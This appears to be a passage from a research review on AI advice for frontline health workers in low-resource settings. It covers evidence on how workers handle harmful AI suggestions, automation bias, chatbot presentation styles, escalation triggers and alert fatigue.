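To find out why the plans improved so little, Abaluck and colleagues used a newer language model, GPT-5, to sort every suggestion by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the doctor's. The AI suggested about 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and 12% would have done neither. Workers followed 34% of all suggestions, and 58% of those they followed were ones that would bring the plan closer to the doctor's.

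| Type of suggestion | Number per patient | Share that pointed towards the doctor's plan | Share that workers followed | Among those followed, share towards the doctor's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 3.8 | 53% | 34% | 58% |
| Prescriptions | 1.0 | 50% | 44% | 59% |
| Laboratory tests | 0.9 | 40% | 45% | 43% |
| Advice to the patient | 0.6 | 57% | 25% | 75% |

(The first row also includes suggestions about the history and examination.)

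Of the suggestions workers followed, 58% pointed towards the doctor's plan, compared with the 53% expected if they had picked at random. They followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought them closer to the doctor's plan and about 34% of those that would have taken them further away. They could tell good advice from bad slightly better than chance for prescriptions, and hardly at all for tests. They did better with advice to the patient, perhaps because judging it takes less medical knowledge.

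This analysis treats the doctor's plan as correct, which it won't always be. Competent doctors often treat the same patient differently, so some suggestions that "pointed away" were probably harmless or even better. But when outside doctors reviewed 59 of the cases, they found a serious error by the treating doctor in only two. The doctor's plan therefore seems a fair standard for judging large differences, but not small ones.

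Part of the problem was the workers' notes. When the researchers replaced the workers' record of symptoms and findings with the doctor's and asked the model for feedback again, its suggestions about tests improved, with about 0.47 per patient pointing towards the doctor's plan, up from 0.37. The model still made more than one suggestion per patient that pointed away from that plan. Teaching workers to examine patients more carefully would make the AI more useful, but it would not solve the problem.

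### Doctors in the room and doctors reading the notes

The outside reviewers of those 59 cases, three academic doctors in Kano, found that AI feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. The treating doctors found an error in 93% of the first drafts for the same patients, and by their judgment the feedback reduced that share by only 4 points, which could easily be chance.

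A manual check suggested that most of the disagreement was over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI tended to push workers to act on the blood pressure, and the reviewers gave this a lot of credit, while the treating doctors gave it less. The reviewers had more training and may have better understood the risk of a stroke in ten years' time. Alternatively, the treating doctors had talked to the patient and may have known that he had come about something else and was unlikely to take pills for years.

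The researchers can't say who was right. They also chose the 59 patients because the treating doctor's ratings were extreme or changed a lot after the feedback, so the gap may not be the same size for ordinary patients. The gap still matters for interpreting the Penda results, because the improvements there were also judged by doctors who read notes. If the reviewers in Kano were right about blood pressure, a 14-day follow-up like Penda's would miss most of the benefit. But officers with AI in the Penda trial didn't diagnose high blood pressure more often. They newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of the patients analysed for this, against 5.5% in the control group.

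Workers' opinions were a poor guide to how well the AI worked. After 95% of visits, they reported that the AI had helped them give better care. They reported an AI error after only 0.5% of visits, yet in a survey at the end of their time in the study, 10 of 18 agreed that the AI had made errors. The researchers suspect that workers kept quiet because reporting an error required a written explanation. At Penda, every clinician with AI Consult who answered a survey also believed that it had improved their care.

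### Lay workers: still waiting for results

None of these results comes from lay workers. The main attempt to test a language model with lay workers' patients is in Rwanda, where Menon and colleagues planned to record 800 consultations by 100 community health workers in two districts. Software would transcribe each recording and translate it from Kinyarwanda into English. GPT-4 would then decide whether to refer the patient, list five possible diagnoses and propose a plan. Twelve general practitioners, in panels of three, would judge the worker's and the model's decisions from the transcript, then judge them again after learning how the patient was 5 or 14 days after the consultation.

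The workers never see the model's output, so it can't harm anyone. This is a sensible first step for a tool used in a new language by workers who may be less able to spot a mistake. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) said results would be available in September 2025, and PATH hoped to start a trial by the end of that year in which workers would use such a tool. The team does not seem to have published results by early December 2026.

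The available evidence on these workers comes from written questions. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers and compared the answers of five models with those of local clinicians. Menon and colleagues, who used the benchmark to plan their study, cite a score of 91% for GPT-4o and 73% for general practitioners. The scores suggest that the model knows enough to be useful, but a worker who writes a clear question has already identified the problem, and the Kano study shows that much can still go wrong when workers turn a good answer into a plan.

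When the Rwandan results appear, they will show whether a model makes better referral decisions than the workers, but not whether workers would accept its advice. The study also excludes emergencies, where a lay worker's decision to refer matters most. This is ethically understandable, and the Penda trial excluded people who needed immediate stabilisation or referral for similar reasons. A Nigerian project may come closer to testing AI as a replacement for expert advice. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes a voice assistant for extension workers as an alternative to phoning a doctor, which requires a doctor to be available.

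### How much expert backup each study had

| | Penda rollout | Penda trial | Kano | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Clinical officer | Clinical officer | Community health extension worker | Lay community health worker |
| Did AI advice reach the worker? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could it change the patient's treatment? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Expert involved in each visit | None as a rule; officers decided and could refer | None as a rule; officers decided and could refer | A doctor examined and treated every patient | None; workers followed the national protocol and could refer |
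| Checks afterwards | Audit, peer review, coaching on alerts, safety reports, phone calls after eight days | Audit, peer review, safety reports, research calls on days 3 and 14, independent safety board | Doctor reviewed the full record that evening or the next day | Worker's follow-up on day 5, and on day 14 if symptoms remained; doctors' review of transcripts for research |

Only the Penda studies let AI advice affect real patients, so everything known about its safety in these settings comes from one private urban network. In the rollout, Penda's staff reviewed every safety report and found no case in which the advice had directly caused harm. They also selected patients with more severe illness for a phone call the next day. The trial added a safety board that could stop the study. Penda's monitoring system was in place before the AI arrived, and few public clinics in the region have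 a comparable one.

The Kano study had the most backup and provides the least evidence about safety, because a doctor treated every patient. Even outside the study, the community clinic had a doctor available by video or phone at all times. The study does give some idea of how much the doctor mattered, because 64% of the workers' unassisted plans contained an error and the AI left that figure almost unchanged. On this evidence, a programme that replaced the doctor's check with the AI's would let most of those errors through.

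None of the studies varied the amount of backup, so they can't show how much of it a programme could remove once workers have AI advice. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that poorer clinics might benefit more than Penda did, because they have more mistakes to prevent. This is plausible, and it is the best argument for introducing AI advice before every clinic has Penda's systems. But the same clinics would find it harder to notice bad advice. Without follow-up calls like Penda's, a clinic may never learn that a child it sent home got worse.

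## Do workers catch the AI's mistakes?

Workers catch some of the AI's mistakes, but not reliably enough to be the only safeguard. In experiments that gave doctors and lay workers wrong answers, the share they accepted ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on how the software presented the answers. In Penda's records, harmful advice reached the final note more than half the time, although the tool still seems to have done more good than harm.

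### Following bad advice and missing what the software missed

Researchers described automation bias in aviation long before chatbots existed. The standard definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, covers two kinds of mistake. A worker makes a *commission error* by giving an antibiotic for a cold because the chatbot recommended it, and an *omission error* by sending home a child with pneumonia because the screen showed green.

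Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both among 120 Australian medical students close to graduation. Each student used a simulated system to prescribe for nine invented patients. Every patient's list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient.

| What the software did | Students who prescribed the dangerous drug | Students who withheld a safe drug |
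|---|---|---|
| No checks | 49% | 7% |
| Warned about the dangerous drug | 8% | 5% |
| Missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one | 78% | 64% |

The students did worse with faulty software than with none, although they could open a drug reference at any time and had instructions to double-check every alert.

These figures can also be used to estimate how flawed a tool can be and still reduce missed errors. If the software catches a share p of the dangerous drugs, students will miss about 8p + 78(1 − p) per cent of them, which is below the unaided 49% when p is above roughly 0.41. A tool that caught 80% would cut missed errors from 49% to 22%, and about seven in ten of the remaining misses would be drugs that the software had passed as safe. This estimate assumes that students trust the software equally whatever its record, and it ignores the effects of false alarms.

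### Why people stop checking

Human-factors researchers usually attribute missed errors to workload, trust and the difficulty of checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several things at once, and at the end of a shift. All three conditions could easily apply to a nurse who sees 70 patients a day.

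The experimental evidence on workload is less clear. Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students with a dose calculation in some scenarios and made other scenarios more complicated, but neither change affected automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on pathology experts who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. One interruption in a laboratory puts less pressure on a worker than a full waiting room does, so these results don't show that workload is harmless.

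Workers come to trust a tool that is usually right, which makes its rare errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

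Workers also need a way to check the AI's answer. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* lists the effort of checking among the main causes of over-reliance, along with complex tasks and mental load. An ASHA can count a child's breaths again if the chatbot's answer seems odd, but she usually can't check whether a recommended drug is safe with the mother's other medicines. She then has to accept the answer or ask somebody.

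### Doctors with planted errors

Knowing about the problem doesn't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three cases. The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

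The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors with flawed advice also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76% of cases compared with 91%.

These scores average all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. Real tools probably make serious errors much less often. If 8% of cases had flawed advice, about the rate of harmful advice in the Penda review, and each flawed case lowered the score by the same 28 points, the average would fall by only about two points. A programme that tracks average accuracy could easily overlook a drop that small, even if a few patients were seriously harmed.

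The trial shows how much doctors depended on the AI's advice being right. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

### Harmful advice in Penda's records

The best evidence from real visits is Agweyu and colleagues' review of the first, button-operated version of AI Consult. Trained Kenyan doctors compared the officer's draft, the AI's response and the final note for each of 1,469 visits between July and September 2024.

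| What the reviewers found | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concern in the officer's own draft | 547 | 37% |
| AI advice fully removed a risk in the draft | 67 | 5% |
| AI advice partly removed a risk in the draft | 51 | 3% |
| Officer kept a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 | 25% |
| AI gave potentially harmful advice | 115 | 8% |
| Officer fully adopted the harmful advice | 25 | 2% |
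| Officer partly adopted the harmful advice | 42 | 3% |

The AI led to no change in the note in 62% of visits. The paper's abstract reports that the AI fully removed risk in 118 visits, but the results show that it removed only part of the risk in 51 of them.

The tool therefore reduced a risk in 118 visits, while harmful advice reached the final note in 67. If each partial case counts as half, the totals are about 93 and 46, or two to one in the tool's favour. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if the harmful advice that officers adopted were, on average, more than about twice as serious as the risks the tool removed. Reviewers rated 37 of the 115 harmful responses (32%) as major concerns, and 137 of the 547 concerns in the officers' drafts (25%) as severe or life-threatening. These ratings don't suggest a twofold difference, though the comparison is rough because the scales differ.

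Penda's quality team found no patient harmed by the advice. This is limited reassurance, because most primary care patients recover even after poor treatment.

More worryingly, the researchers calculated that officers adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. They conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. That may be partly true, but a tendency to leave notes unchanged would produce the same gap. When the researchers re-examined the cases rated as major concerns, most turned out to be omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the officer's draft. An officer counts as adopting such advice if she does nothing, whereas she has to change her plan to benefit from good advice.

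This also means that the count of 67 probably overstates the harm the AI caused, since some officers would have made the same mistake without it. But the review had no comparison group, and officers might have corrected some of the 118 risks themselves before the patient left. The judgements were also somewhat subjective, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

Officers may notice some kinds of error more easily than others. In one record the model expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision", when the officer meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A clinical officer should spot either mistake quickly. Nearly half of the harmful responses contained an unsuitable medicine, which is much harder to spot when the drug is familiar and the reasoning sounds sensible.

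### A chatbot that sounds like a colleague

The presentation of advice can matter as much as its content. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) tested this with 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan who had never used a chatbot based on a language model. The ASHAs saw mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in four styles: a neutral one, one that cited what most ASHAs in the area do, one that told a story about a fellow ASHA, and one that spoke for the state health department.

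Each ASHA judged four answers, about half of them wrong, and said whether she would follow each one. Two were about routine matters, such as when to give a vaccine. The other two were about harder ones, such as what to do when a mother wants to give birth in a facility but her family objects. The correct answer is to keep counselling the family, and the wrong answer told the ASHA to stop. The counts below combine both kinds of question and are calculated from the researchers' published percentages.

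| Style of the chatbot | Correct answers that ASHAs would follow | Wrong answers that ASHAs would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| What most ASHAs do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The story-telling chatbot was also the most popular, winning 53 of its 61 comparisons with other styles, while the health department's chatbot won 11. A programme that chose its chatbot by worker preference would have picked the one whose errors workers were least able to catch.

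The interviews help explain the result. The chatbot wrongly told one ASHA that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. The advice confused her, but she accepted it because the chatbot said a colleague at her health centre had advised the same, and she thought it might be a new rule. Another ASHA already knew the right answer to her question, but said the chatbot's official style made her slow down and compare: "That's how I saw the mistake."

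The official voice made workers more critical, which is surprising because people often defer to authority. Perhaps workers caught wrong answers in that voice more easily because the answers contradicted the official training they remembered. If so, the voice would protect them much less on questions their training never covered. The protection may also fade as workers get used to the voice. The result is based on 25 wrong answers in mock conversations, with no patient waiting, and needs a field test before a ministry relies on it.

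### Are less-trained workers easier to mislead?

Less-trained workers probably follow wrong advice more often. The inexperienced radiologists did, and the less experienced ASHAs in Rajasthan also seemed more trusting, although that difference was not statistically significant. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) describe earlier research in which ASHAs often treated AI output as infallible. *Frontline Health Workers’ Perspectives*, a study of Kenyan workers who used an AI app for skin diseases, reports a risk of over-reliance where workers knew little about skin conditions.

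But none of these studies gave doctors and lay workers the same wrong advice, so they can't show how large the difference is. An inexperienced radiologist is still a doctor, and the ASHAs were tested on questions from their own training manual. A fair test would give the same cases and the same planted errors to doctors, clinical officers and lay workers, and measure how each group does without AI. Without that baseline, researchers can't tell whether a worker gave up a correct judgement or never had one.

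A worker who would have been wrong anyway loses little by following wrong advice. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, its errors are unrelated to the worker's, and everyone always follows it. A doctor who is right 80% of the time alone would gain a correct answer in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2) and lose one in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). A lay worker who is right half of the time alone would gain one in 45% and lose one in 5%, a net gain of 40 percentage points compared with the doctor's 10.

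Simulated consultations with G-AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, provide some support for this. According to Agweyu and colleagues' summary, nurse practitioners and physician associates who used the system seemed to do better than more highly trained doctors, largely because the doctors were too confident in their own plans.

Even so, the lay worker in the example gives wrong care in 10% of cases, all of them cases where the AI was wrong. Nobody in the room can detect these errors, and if an update makes the tool worse, her care gets worse too. Blind reliance may therefore improve care on average and still be unsafe without a check from outside the visit.

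### Drafting before seeing the advice

A worker who writes her own plan first has to think about the patient, and can then notice where the AI disagrees. Workers at Penda and in Kano did this, and it may have prevented some errors. But harmful advice still reached the final note at Penda, and Abaluck and colleagues found that workers in Kano were barely better than chance at picking out the useful suggestions.

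*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested the same order with 46 doctors in dermatology. The doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer about 65% of the time.

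None of this shows that drafting first is better than seeing the advice first. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. The better reason to keep drafts may be that they record what the worker thought before the software influenced her. Without them, the Penda reviewers could not have made the counts in the table above.

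### Explanations and sources

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it should help people spot bad reasoning. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, although the explanations contained errors. Sehgal and colleagues report that ASHAs widely misread even simple visual explanations.

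Doctors can miss an AI's mistake when the sources it cites seem to support it. Chanda and colleagues asked doctors whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

Checking sources was still worthwhile overall. The AI was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting source, and 66% of the time when they did not. A missing source is therefore a useful warning, but workers should keep checking even after they find a supporting one. The doctors were specialists judging textbooks and case reports in their own field, and an ASHA with a phone in a village would probably find this harder. The most useful explanation for her may be one that names a fact she can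 check on the child, such as breaths per minute.

### Confidence signals and reminders

The Pakistani group has also designed a trial of a remedy. According to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, the group planned to enrol 50 doctors with at least ten hours of training in language models. All would see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six written cases, three with planted errors. Half would also get a "nudge" that combines a reminder of how accurate the AI usually is with a coloured signal of its confidence in each case. The group does not seem to have published the result.

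If the new trial is about as precise as the first, it should detect a gain of eight points or more, but it could miss a gain of four or five. A null result would therefore not rule out a small benefit.

A colour signal helps only if it is accurate. If the model is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, the colour won't help the worker spot mistakes, and a green light may stop her from checking. Penda's green lights tracked quality, but doctors still found treatment errors in a third of visits with a green light. A programme can test the signal before workers see it by running the tool silently and comparing its colours with the judgement of doctors who examined the patients.

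### Training and responsibility

The Pakistani doctors were still misled by planted errors after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Lyell and colleagues' students ignored a general instruction to double-check. However, *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which participants did better if they were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system.

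More specific training might work better. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* suggests teaching users when a tool is reliable. Penda's officers could learn, for example, that the model misreads local abbreviations and oxygen levels at altitude, and sometimes recommends drugs that the clinic does not stock. It also seems sensible to include a few convincing mistakes in practice cases from the first day, because the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, which taught them to trust the system. We don't yet know whether such a course would help.

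*Check the box!* also reports that people in flight simulators showed less automation bias when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Health programmes should be careful in applying this. One ASHA in Rajasthan told Wadhwa and colleagues that she had entered 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100, and that when she apologised, her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. She stopped asking about her mistakes. Workers who are afraid of their supervisor may check the AI more carefully, or they may turn to it instead because it won't scold them.

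### Good advice that workers ignore

In the Penda review, ignoring helpful advice was more than five times as common as adopting harmful advice (362 visits against 67). In the randomised trial of the newer version, officers also ignored or only partly followed four in five red alerts. The ASHAs in Rajasthan rejected 18 of 121 correct answers.

Workers may ignore advice because earlier advice was useless. Agweyu and colleagues report that Penda's clinicians lost confidence in the tool when its suggestions did not fit the clinic, such as when it recommended tests they could not order. A few impractical suggestions can therefore make workers less willing to listen when the advice matters.

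This makes some remedies for automation bias risky. If a warning had made Penda's officers half as likely to follow any advice, good or bad, it would have kept harmful advice out of about 34 notes but also lost about 59 of the 118 improvements. A remedy is useful only if it helps workers tell good advice from bad, so programmes testing one should count both how often workers follow harmful advice and how often they reject good advice.

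Some doctors go further and argue that human judgement may now be the weaker part of the system. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, as described by Medical Economics, argues that when AI alone consistently does better than people alone, it also does better than the two together. This could well be true for a written case that contains all the relevant facts, but in a village or a busy clinic, the AI depends on the worker to collect those facts and notice when the notes don't match the patient. The argument is a good reason to make workers justify overriding the tool on narrow, well-tested questions, such as the dose of a common drug by weight, but not to stop them from overriding it.

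### Supervisors can be misled too

A supervisor who reads AI-assisted notes faces the same risk as the worker but has less information, because she has not seen the patient. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively and consistently. None of the experiments above involved supervisors, but the gap in Kano between the doctors who read the notes and those who saw the patients is consistent with this concern.

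A second reader helps less if the same text misleads both readers. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which crews showed as much automation bias as people working alone. Suppose a worker misses 60% of the AI's errors, about the share of wrong answers that the ASHAs accepted. If her supervisor also misses 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated, 36% of the errors get past both. If every explanation that misleads the worker also misleads the supervisor, the second review catches nothing more and 60% of the errors get past both.

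Supervisors can review cases more independently, with little extra effort, by reading the symptoms and measurements first and deciding what they would have done before they open the worker's draft, the AI's advice and the final plan. This does not help if the software has already influenced which symptoms the worker wrote down, so a supervisor sometimes needs to hear from the patient as well.

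## What should make a worker stop and ask?

A worker should stop and ask whenever a listed danger sign appears, even if she feels sure and the software shows no warning. But this rule works only if she looks for the sign, so a programme also needs triggers that don't depend on her, most importantly a way for the patient's family to reach someone. Software alerts can add to these, but serious illness is rare in primary care, so most alerts will be false and workers may learn to ignore them.

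Escalation triggers fall into seven kinds, and each tends to fail in its own way.

| Trigger | Example | Typical failure | Does it depend on the worker's note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed danger sign | A child's lower chest pulls in with each breath | Worker does not look for the sign | Only if software applies the rule |
| Limit on permitted tasks | Blood sugar stays high on the largest metformin dose that a Lesotho worker may give | Worker misjudges what the patient has, or the family ignores the referral | Only if software applies the rule |
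| Software alert | Penda's red window | Too many false alarms | Yes |
| Model's own uncertainty | Chatbot rates its confidence as low | Model is confident and wrong | Yes |
| Disagreement between worker and AI | Officer closes a red alert without changing the plan | Worker accepts a wrong answer, so there is no disagreement | Yes |
| Worker's doubt | Call to Ethiopia's HEP Assist | Worker is confident and wrong | No |
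| Patient's request | Mother messages a nurse on WhatsApp | Family does not realise that the illness is serious, or plays it down | No |

### Danger signs

The best-known fixed rules are the ones WHO and UNICEF wrote for community health workers who treat children under five. Their chart booklet, hosted by the Child Health Task Force (2019), tells workers to refer a child urgently for any one listed sign. The signs include convulsions, vomiting everything, being unable to drink or feed, unusual sleepiness, swelling of both feet, and chest indrawing (the lower chest pulls in as the child breathes). Another is a red reading on a strap around the upper arm, which shows severe malnutrition. Some signs are durations, such as seven days of fever or 14 days of cough.

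Under the rule, a worrying sign still counts when another sign is reassuring. WHO and UNICEF's *Caring for the Sick Child in the Community* (2014) illustrates this with the story of Joseph, who has chest indrawing and a red strap reading but can still drink. The worker helps his mother give him a first dose of amoxicillin and sends them to the health facility straight away.

Workers often don't complete the checks. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, community health workers using the ordinary materials looked for all the relevant danger signs in only 26% of 74 children, compared with 63% of 78 children for workers with a simpler tool and new training, according to *Testing a simplified tool and training package*. The first group made the right referral decision for 84% of children, but that figure is high because most of the children had no danger sign. The first group correctly referred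 7 of the 14 children who had one, and the second group correctly referred 20 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign workers at random, but a simpler checklist looks like a cheap improvement.

Workers who find a danger sign don't always refer the child either. *Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care* reports that workers in rural Uganda recorded danger signs in 229 young children between 2014 and 2018 and referred 78% of them. The other 50 or so should also have been sent to a facility. The records don't show how many signs workers missed. *Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria*, a review, found three studies that measured the share of severe cases workers correctly referred, which ranged from 29% to 70%.

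Results for newborns are better. *Treatment of Infections in Young Infants in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* pooled five studies and found that frontline workers recognised severe illness with 80% *sensitivity* and 86% *specificity*, judged against doctors' assessments. Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill patients identified, and specificity is the share of other patients correctly not flagged. In Bangladesh, workers with a phone-based algorithm and five days of training reached 93% sensitivity and 96% specificity (*Evaluation of community health worker's performance at home-based newborn assessment*). These workers were making planned home visits to check one kind of patient, which is easier than spotting the same signs in a crowded clinic.

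### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and a trigger has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It catches 18 of the 20 and misses 2. It also fires for 10% of the other 980 patients, which makes 98 false alarms. The expert gets 116 escalations, of which 18, or about one in six, are for seriously ill patients.

The trigger isn't bad, but it has 49 chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to catch a serious case. Similarly, in Bangladesh, workers with 36 days of training identified very severe disease in newborns with 73% sensitivity and 98% specificity. *Training programs to improve identification of sick newborns and care-seeking* reports that only 57% of the newborns they classified as very ill really were. These figures imply that about 3.5% of the newborns had very severe disease.

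The proportion of alarms that are real falls further where serious illness is rarer. In the Penda trial, which excluded people who needed emergency care at the start, 31 of 9,347 patients (about 3 in 1,000) died or went to hospital. A trigger that identified those patients with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in only about one of every 34 escalations.

A programme can set the trigger to fire more or less readily. The table compares three settings for 1,000 visits with 20 serious cases. The figures are illustrative, and expert time is calculated at 10 minutes per escalation.

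| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 98% | 14 | 6 | 20 | 6 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 90% | 18 | 2 | 98 | 19 hours |
| Loose | 95% | 80% | 19 | 1 | 196 | 36 hours |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches four more patients and takes about 14 more hours of expert time, or 3.4 hours per patient. Moving from middle to loose catches one more patient and takes another 16.5 hours. That may still be worth a nurse's time if the patient would otherwise die, but only if she has the hours. The middle setting escalates about 12% of visits to her, close to the 10% at which one supervisor could cover eight clinic workers. With the loose setting, she could cover only four.

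Making a trigger more accurate helps more than changing its setting. If specificity rose from 90% to 98% with no loss of sensitivity, false alarms would fall from 98 to 20 and nearly half of the escalations would be real. One way to raise specificity is to combine signs. A rule that fires on fever alone will flag many children with a passing virus, while one that requires both fever and a stiff neck is much more specific.

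### Limits on permitted tasks

Workers can also need to escalate when a case is beyond what they may treat. The Lesotho app, for instance, sent patients to the facility when the highest permitted dose had failed. The malaria review found that workers referred a median of 17% of patients, most often because the patients had signs of severe illness or symptoms the worker could not treat.

Such limits are easy to write down and don't depend on the worker feeling unsure. But she can follow them only if she knows what the patient has. A rule that she may treat malaria but not meningitis doesn't help if she mistakes meningitis for malaria.

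Families may also see less reason to follow a referral. In a Sierra Leone programme described in the malaria review, about 90% of patients referred for severe malaria reached the health centre, but only 1% of those referred after a negative malaria test did. Some of the patients with negative tests probably had a minor illness, but others may have had pneumonia or another infection that the worker could not treat. A programme that relies on task limits needs to count how many referred patients arrive.

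### Alerts that workers learn to ignore

Most evidence on *alert fatigue*, the tendency to respond less to warnings after seeing too many, comes from hospitals. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, staff in different health systems overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction alerts. At one large medical centre, staff got an average of 48 alerts per admission, of which 92% were clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower criteria, which cut alerts by 75%.

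People don't seem to override fewer alerts as they gain experience. In two large medical centres, doctors overrode 83% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 88% in 2013 (*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*).

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue: overload, where a busy clinician can't sort useful alerts from useless ones, and desensitisation, where a clinician stops responding to an alert after seeing it many times. Sending fewer alerts should help with overload, and removing repeats should help with desensitisation. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant than nurses who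 got fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance at a single point in time, so the alerts may not be the cause.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a perfect clinician would override 92% of them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends tracking the reasons for overrides and what happened to the patients, as well as the override rate. This seems right, because tired workers and badly designed alerts can both raise the override rate.

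Frontline workers get fewer alerts than hospital staff, but they can still get many. With the middle setting above, a clinical officer who sees 20 patients a day would get two or three alerts a day and a real one about every three days. Penda's tool fired much more often. Even at the end of the rollout, at least one first check came back red in about 35% of visits, or seven of 20 patients a day. Small design faults can add more alerts. In an early test version of AI Consult, according to Korom and colleagues, closing a red window could start another check before the officer had finished typing, which produced another red window. Penda fixed this before the rollout.

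### When the model is unsure or the worker disagrees

Language models' own confidence ratings don't seem good enough to decide which cases to escalate, although escalating only when the software is unsure would save a lot of expert time. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 invented psychiatric cases and asked how soon the person needed care. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). They rated their confidence as high in all 23, and in 96% of trials overall. A rule that escalated cases with low or medium confidence would have caught none of the missed emergencies.

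A programme could instead ask the model the same question several times and escalate if the answers differ. This would catch some unstable answers, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

Disagreement between worker and AI is a more promising trigger because it combines two opinions. When a worker leaves a red alert unresolved, the software could pass the case to a supervisor during the visit. But at Penda this would have escalated 20% of visits even after coaching, twice the rate in the eight-worker example. A programme would probably have to limit the trigger to a few dangerous disagreements, such as when the AI recommends hospital and the worker plans to send the child home.

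This trigger also can't catch a mistake that both make, and it needs a plan that the worker wrote before seeing the advice.

### Doubt and requests for help

Relying on the worker's doubt takes the least expert time, and it can bring in cases that no rule covers, such as a child who looks wrong to someone who has seen hundreds of children. It misses mistakes the worker is confident about, and it fails when asking feels risky, as for the ASHA who stopped asking about her mistakes after a public scolding. Too much doubt leads to unnecessary referrals, as when South African nurses referred patients whom they could have started on HIV treatment themselves.

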